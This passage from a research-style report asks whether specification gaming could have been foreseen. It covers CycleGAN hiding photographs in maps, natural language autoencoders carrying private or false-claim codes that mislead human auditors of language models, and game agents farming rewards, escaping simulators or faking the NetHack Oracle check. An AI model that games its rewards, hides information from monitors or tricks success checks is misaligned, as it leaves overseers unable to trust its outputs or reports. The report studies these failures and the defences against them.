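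Jamie Hayes and George Danezis of University College London applied this setup to images. In *Generating Steganographic Images via Adversarial Training*, posted at the start of March 2017, one network hid a message in an image, another recovered it, and a third tried to tell altered images from clean ones. G, F and the map discriminator have almost exactly these roles in CycleGAN, except that the need for a hidden message follows from the reconstruction loss, whereas Hayes and Danezis asked for one explicitly. Hayes and Danezis's paper came out only weeks before CycleGAN's, so Zhu and his co-authors may well not have read it while designing the network. Abadi and Andersen's paper had been available for about five months by then.

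*Steganographic Generative Adversarial Networks*, by Denis Volkhonskiy and colleagues, also from March 2017, would have been less help despite its title, because it uses a network to generate suitable cover images and leaves the hiding to conventional algorithms. Baluja's demonstration that networks can hide one full-size picture inside another came out only at the end of the year.

The step about the discriminator had the least support. CycleGAN's discriminators classify overlapping patches of 70 × 70 pixels, so they focus on local texture, and the code turned out to be hidden in fine texture. Zhu and colleagues also trained them on a store of 50 earlier generated images as well as the newest ones, which gave a discriminator repeated chances to learn what a map containing the code looks like. A designer could reasonably have expected it to detect a faint regular pattern. Chu and colleagues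 left open why it did not. A weaker version of the argument still holds if the code reduces the generator's reconstruction loss by more than it increases the adversarial loss. In March 2017 that was plausible, but nobody had shown it.

The closest experiments on record would have misled a designer. Pedro Tabacof and colleagues in December 2016, and Jernej Kos and colleagues in February 2017, attacked variational autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and rebuild it, by altering the input so that the network would rebuild a different picture. As Chu and colleagues note, these attacks needed changes that a person could see. A designer who read about them would have concluded that a signal had to be visible to control a whole picture. F turned out to be much easier to steer, and its training together with G probably explains much of the difference.

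### A test with pictures they already had

Researchers could have tested for the hidden code without this literature. Zhu and colleagues evaluated CycleGAN on places for which they had both the real photograph x and the real map y. F could therefore produce two photographs of the same place, F(y) from the real map and F(G(x)) from the map G generated.

If G's map contained only what it appears to show, F(G(x)) and F(y) should be about equally accurate, with roads and buildings roughly where they belong but invented roofs. If F(G(x)) restores the actual roofs and F(y) does not, the extra detail must come from something in G's map that the real map lacks. G's maps also contain visible mistakes, which complicates the comparison a little, but those mistakes would not put a dozen dots back in their correct places. The designers made both types of picture for the paper, so the test would have required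 little more than comparing them side by side.

They could also have saved the generated map as a JPEG and used F to restore the photograph from the copy. This would have taken one extra line of code. In 2016, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Zoubin Ghahramani and Daniel Roy published a study of how JPEG compression affects adversarial images, so the idea of using it to disturb faint patterns was available too.

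Tests like these work only once a network exists, so the designers could not have used them to predict the hidden code before the first training run, but could have used them to find it before the paper came out. Judged by what a practical test at the time would have revealed, the hidden code was knowable in March 2017. But the designers lacked a reason to run the test, because the one result that should have seemed odd was a success, and the generated maps and reconstructions looked right.

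### Why the inference was easy to miss

No one is known to have predicted the code in the months between CycleGAN's release and the code's discovery. Zhu and colleagues released their program with the paper, so anyone could inspect or train the network, and they published the work in the proceedings of ICCV, a leading computer-vision conference, in October 2017. If the five steps were obvious, one might expect a reviewer or a user to have written them down. But very few people may have asked where the detail in the reconstructions came from, which would make the lack of a known prediction weaker evidence that the steps were hard to foresee. Most users wanted the translated picture and had no reason to look at the reconstruction.

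Consistency checks also had a good reputation. As Zhu and colleagues point out, programs that track objects in video had relied on a forward-backward check for decades. The program follows a point from one frame to the next and back again, and if it doesn't return to where it started, something went wrong. The intermediate result is a pair of coordinates, which leaves little room for a hidden message. CycleGAN uses the same check, but it offers much less protection there because the intermediate result is an image of nearly 200,000 numbers, which one network produces and another learns to interpret.

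Their analogy with language has a similar gap. When a translator turns an English sentence into French and a colleague turns it back, the result is some evidence of how good the French is, because the colleague has only the French to work from. But if the two had practised together for weeks, and been paid according to how closely the final English matched the original, they might have agreed that a double space in the French means "the roof was pale".

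The five-step argument also benefits from hindsight, because it includes only the considerations that led to the hidden code. In March 2017, pairing an information-rich collection with a poorer one could also have led to blurred reconstructions, training that never settled, maps that encoded the photograph in visible colours, or a discriminator that detected every attempt to hide information. The designers had already seen generators collapse to a single output and label maps come out almost entirely wrong, and they spent their effort on those failures.

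Chu and colleagues ended their paper with a general warning about objectives that chain networks together, since one network may exploit another's vulnerability to adversarial examples. They recommended a careful analysis of common designs with this structure. They apparently thought the field still needed this advice in December 2017, which suggests that the connection was not yet common knowledge even among specialists. The relevant ideas had been published, but in separate literatures. People who worked on image translation read the work in their own field, and research on adversarial examples dealt mostly with attackers outside the system, whereas in CycleGAN the attack came from the training procedure itself.

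### Kind, mechanism and instance

CycleGAN's designers could have foreseen this kind of cheating in 2017, and they partly did. They knew that their losses could not distinguish a sensible reversible translation from a silly one, and they gave examples. They could safely have predicted that CycleGAN would sometimes satisfy the cycle-consistency loss without translating properly, and their remarks on swapped labels and sunsets come close to that prediction.

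In 2017, someone could have foreseen that G might hide the photograph in faint variations that F learns to read, but doing so required an unusual combination of knowledge. They would have had to notice that the map could hold much more information than it needed to, and to know that networks respond to invisible patterns and can learn a private code from a loss alone. All of this was public by March 2017. Even then, they could have predicted the hidden code only as a serious possibility, because the discriminator's behaviour was uncertain and the most similar experiments suggested that the signal would be visible. That possibility would still have been enough to justify a JPEG test.

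It is harder to say whether the designers *should* have foreseen the hidden code. They were building a research tool and judging it by the pictures it produced, and the code did no harm to anyone who only wanted the map. Someone who planned to use the reconstruction as proof that the translation was accurate would have had a much stronger reason to ask what the map contained.

No calculation available in 2017, and probably none available now, could have predicted the particular code this network learned. The code spread the information for a single tree across the map, which its discoverers found "surprisingly non-local". When they masked out the distant changes, F still drew the tree, so part of what G wrote was not needed to draw it. Details like these come from training a network and measuring what it does.

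None of this shows what the four designers thought. The idea of hidden information may never have occurred to them, or it may have seemed a side issue in a paper about translation. They may also have noticed the odd detail, been unable to explain it, and simply reported that reconstructions were very close even for maps.

In *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation* (2020), Park, Efros and Zhu, with Richard Zhang, proposed a method without cycle consistency, partly because they considered the assumption of a bijection too restrictive. The hidden code had been public for more than two years by then, so their change of view does not show what they had expected in March 2017. The common statement that CycleGAN's developers "did not predict" the code is probably true, but the only evidence for it is that they published no such prediction.

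## Designers who later expected hidden codes

Within two years of the discovery of CycleGAN's hidden code, some designers were using the discovery to predict how other models would behave. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) adopted Chu and colleagues' explanation that the generator hides whatever a many-to-one mapping would otherwise lose. This explanation doesn't depend on CycleGAN's particular design, so they expected the same behaviour from any image translator trained with cycle consistency on such a mapping.

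### Testing the prediction

Bashkirova and colleagues tested CycleGAN and two other image translators, UNIT and MUNIT. UNIT converts both kinds of image into a shared internal code, and MUNIT separates an image's content from its style. MUNIT has no explicit cycle-consistency loss, so the researchers added one.

Two of their datasets match detailed images with plainer ones. One contains aerial photographs and Google maps, and the other contains frames from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and their label maps. The third, SynAction, shows computer-generated people performing various actions. The task was to turn one actor into another against the same background, so each frame had only one correct counterpart. They included it to test whether networks hide information even when the mapping is one-to-one.

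All three translators hid information. In one game frame, CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, then restored the car perfectly from that label map. Bashkirova and colleagues call it surprising that CycleGAN also hid information on SynAction. Their argument explains when a network must hide something to reconstruct its input, but a network that can draw everything openly won't necessarily do so. A generator that draws an arm slightly wrong also loses information, and a faint signal could make up for the loss.

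They tried two defences. The simpler one adds weak random noise to the generated map before F turns it back into a photograph:

L_noisy = E[‖F(G(x) + noise) − x‖₁]

The noise drowns out a faint code, so the network gains little by learning one. The designers looked for the lowest noise level that removed details such as road texture from the reconstruction, because a label map without a hidden code could not have conveyed them.

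The other defence, the guess loss, adds a discriminator that receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and has to pick out the fake. The rationale is that the ordinary discriminator may miss the code because it never receives a real and a generated image of the same scene. It is less clear why the guess loss should discourage hiding, since a code that restored the photograph perfectly would leave the added discriminator with nothing to detect. The runs with the guess loss also gave cycle consistency much less weight, with λ at 1 and 2 for the two directions on the map data instead of 10 and 10. That change alone would weaken the incentive to hide, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

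To measure hiding, Bashkirova and colleagues used the fact that real maps and label maps contain only a few flat colours. Let Q be an operation that replaces every pixel with the nearest permitted colour, which wipes out faint variations. In the notation used for CycleGAN, their reconstruction-honesty score is

RH = average of ( ‖F(Q(G(x))) − x‖ − ‖F(G(x)) − x‖ )

If the map contains only what it appears to show, cleaning it barely affects the reconstruction and the score is near zero. A high score means that F relied on shades that a real map would not have. They also measured sensitivity, or how much the reconstruction changes as they add increasingly strong noise to the map. Lower is better for both measures, but the numbers are comparable only within a row.

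| Dataset and measure | Plain CycleGAN | With noise | With guess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps, honesty score | 21.8 | 12.3 | 7.5 |
| Google Maps, sensitivity | 251 | 222 | 235 |
| Game frames, honesty score | 27.4 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Game frames, sensitivity | 447 | 94 | 213 |
| SynAction, sensitivity | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The defences worked well on the game frames and SynAction, but results were mixed on Google Maps. The guess loss cut the honesty score by two thirds on Google Maps but sensitivity by only 6%, so F still reacted strongly to faint changes in the map. Some hiding also persisted on the game frames, where networks trained with the guess loss still restored road markings that the label maps don't show.

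Reducing the code made mistakes easier to notice. One network trained with guess loss had no green and white truck in its training data, and it labelled the green part of one as vegetation and the white part as building. Its reconstruction only roughly resembled the truck, whereas plain CycleGAN had perfectly reconstructed the car it had mislabelled.

### Filtering the code out or giving it a channel

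Hidden codes can do practical harm when people use CycleGAN to make training data. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, wanted to train software to find cell nuclei in microscope images without labelling thousands of nuclei by hand. They drew masks made of random ellipses and had CycleGAN turn each mask into a realistic microscope image, so that the mask would label the nuclei in that image. In one severe case the image showed a single nucleus, yet the generator that turns images back into masks restored the full mask almost perfectly. Software trained on such pairs would learn from masks that label many nuclei missing from the images.

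The generator could have drawn every nucleus, so the many-to-one argument does not explain this case. Utz and colleagues suggest that the discriminator does not penalise missing nuclei because a microscope image looks just as real without some of them. Together with the SynAction result, this suggests more generally that a network may hide information whenever training makes hiding it easier than showing it.

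Their remedy uses the discrete cosine transform, the calculation behind JPEG compression, which breaks an image into patterns from coarse to fine. During training, they removed the finest half of these patterns before the second generator received the image. The restored masks then matched the nuclei visible in the images. But the first generator still left out some nuclei that were in the original masks, so Utz and colleagues used the restored masks as the answer key.

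They judged the software by its F1 score, which accounts for both false detections and missed nuclei. The score rose from 68.6 with plain CycleGAN to 74.0 with the filter. A denoising network proposed by other researchers did about as well, at 74.7, but left some hidden nuclei behind. Adding random noise removed the code but made training so unstable that the score averaged 50.3 and varied widely between runs. On a second dataset, with more uniform nuclei, there was less hiding and the filter raised the score by only 2 points.

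In 2024 *StegoGAN*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, put the hidden signal to use. Many maps have printed place names, which aerial photographs don't show. Translating a map into a photograph and back therefore requires a hidden code too, and CycleGAN can restore the correct names of towns from photographs that look ordinary. The same mismatch causes a visible fault when the network draws a map from a photograph. It prints invented names because the real maps it has to imitate have names. In medical scans, the equivalent fault is an invented tumour.

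StegoGAN sends this information through a separate channel. As the system turns a map into a photograph, a small added network scores whether each internal feature has a counterpart in photographs. Features with a counterpart go into the photograph, while the others, such as place names, bypass it and are added back when the system rebuilds the map. A little noise added to the photograph keeps the system from hiding information there. During training, the generator that draws maps from photographs also receives the bypassed features, so it can satisfy the discriminator without inventing names. After training, it works without those features and draws maps without names. On 900 French test maps with no place names, the average pixel error (root mean square) was 22.5, compared with 27.0 for CycleGAN.

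### Asking for less than an exact copy

All these methods still reward an accurate reconstruction. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Adversarial Consistency Loss*, Zhao, Wu and Dong (2020) required only that the image translated back resemble the source. Their generators take random numbers as well as an image, so they can produce many acceptable versions of one face. A discriminator receives the source face paired with either the face translated back or a random variation of the source, and training makes the two kinds of pair hard to tell apart.

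If the task is to remove glasses, the face translated back can wear different glasses from the original, so the face without glasses need not preserve any trace of the original pair. Zhao and colleagues wanted to eliminate visible traces, such as the outline of the old frames, and did not test for hidden codes. But their change removes much of the incentive for such codes, because restoring the exact source no longer earns a better score than producing a good variation. The randomness is essential because without it, as they point out, the source would have only one variation and the requirement would be almost as strict as before.

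### Descriptions in place of maps

By 2026 researchers were using the same structure to study language models. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations, which people cannot read directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one network, V, to describe an activation h in English and another, R, to rebuild the activation from the description:

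L = E[‖R(V(h)) − h‖²]

This design works like CycleGAN's conversion of a photograph to a map and back, with a description in place of the map. Chalnev developed the same design independently in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026), basing it explicitly on cycle consistency. A hidden code would matter more here than in a street map, because people rely on the descriptions to check models for dangerous behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), report that such systems are commonly used in audits before a model's release. A related worry is that when language models write out their reasoning, it may not reflect what produced the answer.

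Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list steganography as a failure they "may have expected", because both networks are powerful enough to work out a code. They wrote this after their experiments, so it doesn't prove that they predicted it. In some early runs, the text had already become garbled while the reconstructions improved, which amounted to a private code. In response, they first trained both networks on ordinary summaries written by the language model Claude. They also penalised V for straying from that style. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) write that this penalty keeps V from producing text that R can exploit but people cannot understand.

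Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for subtler codes by rewording the descriptions without changing their meaning. They paraphrased them, shuffled their points or translated them into French, then had R rebuild the activations. This is the counterpart of adding noise to a map, since it would destroy a code in the choice or order of words. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, and the drop in quality did not grow during training. The researchers found little evidence of steganography, though they think it would probably develop under strong enough training pressure.

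But a paraphrase keeps the claims in a description, so it cannot expose a code made of false claims. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for such codes in small artificial systems built so that the true content of every activation was known. Changing one claim at a time showed that R depended on false claims in all five standard training runs. One code used a detail that the model had not yet read, so the activation could not have contained it.

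Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor R with one that had never trained with V. The share of code-carrying claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The codes were therefore specific to each pair of networks trained together. They disappeared when Dingeto trained the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to extract from its activations.

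The evidence from full-size language models is mixed. Dingeto tested a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and found that the reconstruction survived paraphrase and depended mainly on the general topic. Only about 2% of specific claims had a detectable effect. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) predicted that private conventions might arise and tested for them with a similar swap, replacing the original reconstructor with an outside one. The outside reconstructor did as well as the original for the Qwen autoencoder, but the original did better on some tests for an autoencoder built on Gemma-3-12B, which suggests a private convention.

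A good reconstruction can mislead even without a private code. Denamganaï had a language model use the descriptions to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of close but false ones. It closed only 12% of the gap between uninformed and perfect ranking for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with at least 92% when it read the conversation itself. Denamganaï also proved that no reconstruction score can rule the problem out. If V consistently swapped the meanings of its words and R swapped them back, the score would stay the same but a human reader would be misinformed. CycleGAN's losses allowed the same kind of swap when it exchanged the labels for trees and buildings.

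*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that comes close to that extreme. The researchers first trained an autoencoder on summaries that Claude had made false on purpose. After full training, it recovered 68% of the variation in the activations, against 70% for a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. R may have needed only a few accurate fragments, especially the last word of the text, or it may have learned to read a pattern in the false claims. A side experiment supports the first explanation. An autoencoder first trained on only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries, which describes the last word, still recovered 67%.

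A designer who knows the CycleGAN case can now predict the mechanism from a system's structure alone. If one network writes an intermediate message and another learns to rebuild the input from it, the message may carry more information than it appears to. The amount of hidden information is harder to predict, partly because one step of the 2017 argument does not apply to text. CycleGAN's training calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would help F. Words cannot change by tiny amounts, and in the system of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues V learns only from a score for each complete description, so it has to find a useful code by trial and error. Its descriptions also have fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves far less room for a code than a map's nearly 200,000 colour values. These differences probably make hidden codes rarer in text than in images, but the results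 for Qwen and Gemma suggest that designers still have to test each system.

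## Game-playing agents that exploited scores and simulators

Researchers often train reinforcement learning agents on games, partly because a game's score can serve as the reward. Games also have explicit rules, and designers can sometimes use them to calculate which strategy will earn the most points. CycleGAN's hidden code was much harder to predict this way.

### The boat that never finished

CoastRunners is a computer game in which motorboats race around a course. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for making progress. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explained that the company's researchers had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

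The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after a boat hit them. It drove in a large circle, reaching the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Even so, it scored about 20% more on average than human players, and more than a boat could earn by completing the course normally.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can raise the score. Suppose each target is worth 100 points, a good player hits 30 of them on the two-minute run to the finish, and the three lagoon targets reappear every ten seconds.

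Finishing the race: 30 × 100 = 3,000 points

Circling for two minutes: 12 × 3 × 100 = 3,600 points

Circling wins by 20%. More generally, if a player can hit n targets along the course, the race takes T seconds and the lagoon targets reappear every τ seconds, circling pays more whenever

3T / τ > n

The value of a target cancels out when comparing the two strategies, so the designers needed only a count of the targets and a stopwatch. But the result is sensitive to timing. If the targets took 13 seconds to reappear, the boat could complete only nine rounds, worth 2,700 points, and finishing the race would score more. Someone working with rough figures might have misjudged which strategy scored higher, but they would have noticed that the scores were close.

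Specialists had known about this kind of loop for years. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that they had rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point. A year later Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to reward progress without this risk. Let Φ(s) measure how far the agent has got in situation s. Leaving aside the discounting of later rewards, a safe bonus for moving from s to s′ is

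F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is the distance covered along the course, the boat gains ten points for going ten metres forward and loses ten for going ten metres back, so a trip that ends where it began earns no points. The lagoon targets, however, gave the boat points on every lap. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind explain the case this way, although they describe the points for hitting targets as a bonus given to the agent to help it learn. OpenAI describes them as the game's own scoring.

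Amodei had already written about the general problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which devoted a section to reward hacking and noted that agents were exploiting glitches to win video games. The paper gave the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that earned a reward for each mess it cleaned up and therefore made new messes. A boat that hits the same three targets over and over is doing nearly the same thing.

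That paper came out in June 2016, six months before OpenAI published its post on 21 December. Amodei is the only person who co-wrote both. Clark and Amodei did not say when the team chose the game or first noticed the boat circling, so the team may have made its assumption about the score before the paper appeared. But by the time the post came out, Amodei had predicted this kind of failure in print and come close to describing its mechanism.

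Amodei and colleagues also considered the objection that such cases only show that individual designers were incompetent. They replied that the errors have general causes, such as goals that an agent can only partly observe, which make it hard to choose the right objective. CoastRunners partly supports both views. The calculation was easy, yet a team that included an expert on reward hacking apparently didn't do it, perhaps because a racing game's score seemed too ordinary to need checking.

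No one could have spotted the problem from the score alone, because it looked like the result of better-than-human racing, but anyone who watched the boat could see it. Dharna and colleagues point out that the layout of the course mattered as much as the scoring rule, and that without the lagoon the same rule might have produced a boat that raced.

### Shields that grow back

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit and can observe only part of the battlefield, so the agents have to learn to cooperate. The designers rewarded them for damaging enemies, measured as lost hit points or shield points. But the shields of one race, the Protoss, regrow, so agents could earn reward repeatedly by damaging the same shields.

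Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that when the agents could have killed a Protoss unit, they let its shield recover and then shot the shield down again, repeating the cycle to collect more reward.

This loop works like the cyclist's, because the reward increased when a shield fell and did not decrease when it grew back. For example, if an enemy had 100 hit points and 50 shield points, killing it directly would earn 150. Shooting down its shield ten times before killing it would earn 10 × 50 + 100 = 600. If the designers had deducted points for regrowth, the nine recoveries would have subtracted 450, and both strategies would have earned 150.

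Samvelyan did not say whether anyone had considered this beforehand, but the designers had all the information they needed to predict it. Shield regrowth is a basic rule of the game, the designers wrote the reward, and the example of the circling boat had been public for more than two years.

The other exploit appeared in early experiments that gave no reward for intermediate steps, according to Jakob Foerster, another member of the team. The rewards rose during training, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they found the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The software then handed the units back to StarCraft's built-in computer player, which was good enough to win. The team changed the software so that the built-in player no longer took over.

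Dharna and colleagues say the agents broke the simulator after the designers fixed the shield reward. Foerster, however, said the running away happened in "the first experiments", which suggests the opposite order. Both men gave their accounts years later. In either order, fixing one fault left the other in place. Rewarding only the result of the battle matches the designers' purpose about as closely as a reward can, and it removes any gain from farming shields, but it does nothing about a computer player waiting outside the boundary.

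To foresee the second exploit, the designers had to know what happened when one piece of software handed over to the other. Whoever wrote the handover could have known, but probably saw it as a technical detail that didn't affect the reward. The designers could have exposed the exploit without any training by scripting a few foolish strategies, such as standing still or walking off the edge of the map, and checking whether any of them won. This test is easy to run, but someone has to think of including the edge of the map.

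### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders gained a point if the seekers could see none of them and lost a point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite reward. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

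OpenAI's researchers wanted new behaviour from their hide-and-seek agents, since they were studying what tools and strategies competition would produce. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, they had predicted hiding, chasing and fort-building. The agents developed six strategies, one after another.

| Strategy | Appeared after about | What the designers reported |
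|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | The first games | Predicted |
| Hiders build forts from boxes | 25 million games | Predicted |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | 100 million | Not surprised |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | 110 million | Not surprised, and expected no further strategies |
| Seekers ride boxes to the forts | 380 million | Surprised |
| Hiders lock the boxes before building | 458 million | Surprised |

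The researchers gave these reports after the experiment, so they are weaker evidence than a prediction written in advance.

The fifth strategy became known as box surfing. The seekers could no longer move the locked ramps, but they could still climb them. They dragged a box to a ramp, climbed up, stepped onto the box and rode it to the hiders' fort. This worked because the simulator applies a force directly to an agent's body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grabs it carries the box along. A person walks by pushing against the ground and couldn't move a box this way, because the pull on the box and the reaction on the person's body would cancel out.

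The designers had written the movement rule and could have tested its consequence in minutes by placing an agent on a box and making it grab and move. But the agents could combine climbing, grabbing and locking in an enormous number of ways, and nothing made this combination stand out. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected it.

A small trial run would not have helped much either, because it would have given designers no sign that agents could surf on boxes. Each update in the main experiment used 64,000 short stretches of play. When Baker and colleagues reduced this to 16,000 or 8,000, training never reached even the fourth strategy. With no interior walls and one agent on each team, only two strategies appeared.

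Agents also exploited the arena's original lack of a boundary. Some hiders picked up an object to shield themselves and ran away forever. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would then always win. Packt Hub, a technology site that listed the exploits from OpenAI's announcement, reported that hiders ran away like this only in rare cases. The designers added walls and a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

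Hiders then learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall, where the seekers could not use it. This is a real case of the leaky wall in the tidying robot example. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. OpenAI said in its announcement that agents had used strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

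The other team of agents, the hiders, responded to box surfing by learning to lock the boxes during the preparation time. This defense was incomplete, and their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before they had locked every box.

In a variant of the game where the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. The hiders instead pushed the still-frozen seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers tried different penalties for approaching the arena's walls, which made the strategy appear sooner or later but did not eliminate it. They called the strategy completely surprising, although a close reading of the rule that froze the seekers would have shown that it stopped them from acting but not from being moved.

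Baker and colleagues present box surfing in their main results as evidence that competition produces sophisticated tool use, and in their discussion as one of several "unwanted behaviors" that exploit inaccuracies in the simulator. Both descriptions are fair. Riding a box helps seekers find the hiders, which is their goal in the game, but the technique would not work with a real box, and the researchers hoped for skills that would transfer to the physical world.

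### Hallucinating the goal

In the dungeon game *NetHack*, a character called the Oracle lives several levels below the start. One task in the NetHack Learning Environment, a version of the game for training agents, gives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle and no reward for progress toward it. Agents almost never find the Oracle by chance, and no method had made meaningful progress on the task without learning from expert demonstrations.

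Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, supplied a second reward that would guide the agent in the meantime. They had the language model Llama 2 read pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and choose the one that suggested better play. Using 500,000 pairs, they trained a small network to give any message a score, r_int, and then trained the agent on a weighted sum:

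r = α₁ r_int + α₂ r_task

Here r_task is the reward for finding the Oracle, and α₁ and α₂ set how much each part counts. The agent completed the task in about 30% of games. Dharna and colleagues, who cite the version published in 2024, give 40%.

When Klissarov and colleagues looked at how the agent played, they found that it almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations, then killed and ate it. To a hallucinating character, monsters look like other creatures, and their appearance keeps changing. The agent approached a monster and stayed close without attacking, even if the monster attacked, until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The software then marked the task complete, because it checked only whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle.

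The NetHack agent's behaviour counts as deception in the functional sense because training favoured it for making the check register an Oracle that wasn't there. The agent's own view of the game contained the same false Oracle. The boat's behaviour in the CoastRunners lagoon doesn't count as deception in this sense, because the points accurately counted the targets it hit.

Klissarov and colleagues called the behaviour surprising. Someone who knew *NetHack* well and read the code for the task could have predicted the mechanism, since hallucination changes how characters look and the code identified them by their appearance. Amodei and colleagues had also described the general idea in 2016. They discussed simulated agents that distort their own perception to appear successful, and proposed building more realistic versions for experiments. Agents had also gamed *NetHack* before. Dharna and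 colleagues report that in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of trying to progress towards the end of the game.

The hallucination loophole had gone unnoticed because earlier agents were not good enough to use it. An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find it. The agent trained with the language model's preferences as well learned to fight and stay alive, so it could wait for the mold. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", in which two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately can lead to an exploit together. The highest-scoring messages also include offers to eat the corpses of a rat and another animal. These may have helped the agent learn to eat what it killed, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

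Nobody could have predicted the exact behaviour from the instructions to Llama 2. Klissarov and colleagues reworded them with little change in meaning, for instance by calling the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asking the model to comment on its uncertainty. An agent trained with the resulting reward went down through the dungeon to find the real Oracle. The rewording changed Llama 2's preferences only slightly, but this was enough to lead training to a different strategy.

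The exploit was easy to detect once the agent had learned it. The Oracle never appears on the first level, so recording the depth of each success would have revealed the problem. Before that, every agent failed the task, so there were no suspicious successes to notice. Klissarov and colleagues also tested a corrected task that counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Their method still performed well, though its success rate was lower.

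### When a more capable agent changes strategy

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had already studied how an agent's abilities affect reward hacking. They deliberately designed nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. Some gave a goal the wrong weight, while others measured it by the wrong quantity or measured only part of what mattered. The researchers trained agents on each flawed reward and judged them by a "true" reward not used in training.

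They mainly varied the size of the network, changing the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more of the flawed reward. In five of the nine cases they also earned less of the true reward, and in four of those five the decline was sudden.

| Task | Flawed rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
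| *Riverraid* | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, agents controlled some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The true goal was mainly to keep journeys short, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, but larger ones stopped them on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down.

A calculation like the one for the boat shows why this increases the reward. Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges at 15 metres per second and the others slow from 20 to 18, the average speed is (10 × 18 + 15) / 11 ≈ 17.7. If it stays put, the average is (10 × 20 + 0) / 11 ≈ 18.2, so the reward is higher even though the passenger in the waiting car never arrives.

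A designer could do this calculation before training, but results from small networks would give little warning. Pan and colleagues also found that, in most cases, the flawed and true rewards rose and fell together across repeated runs, even for agents that had learned an exploit. A designer who had tested the reward on early agents would usually have found it a good proxy. The researchers concluded that extrapolating trends from less capable systems is not enough to ensure safety.

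They then tried to detect exploits automatically by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent they trusted. They scored each detector by how often it rated a problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector for each task scored between 71% and 89%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The designers would have had to know beforehand which detector suited the exploit. Each test set also had only 10 to 23 agents.

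Nine hand-made rewards can't show how common sudden shifts are, and three of the four shifts occurred in traffic simulations. Whether performance declined in the other cases depends on what one counts as the true goal. In the pandemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It did worse only because the true reward included the political damage from restricting people who could see little sign of infection. In the insulin task, the larger network reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but raised the cost of treatment, a trade-off some patients would prefer.

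The study's designers were building flawed rewards on purpose, but it also produced an exploit they had not planned. They rewarded *Riverraid* agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and some agents found a simulator bug that held their plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

Later cases partly support this picture. The hallucinating agent fits it well, because it needed new abilities before it could reach the loophole. But its equally capable counterpart, which had reworded instructions, searched for the real Oracle, so network size or general ability alone does not determine whether an agent will adopt an exploit.

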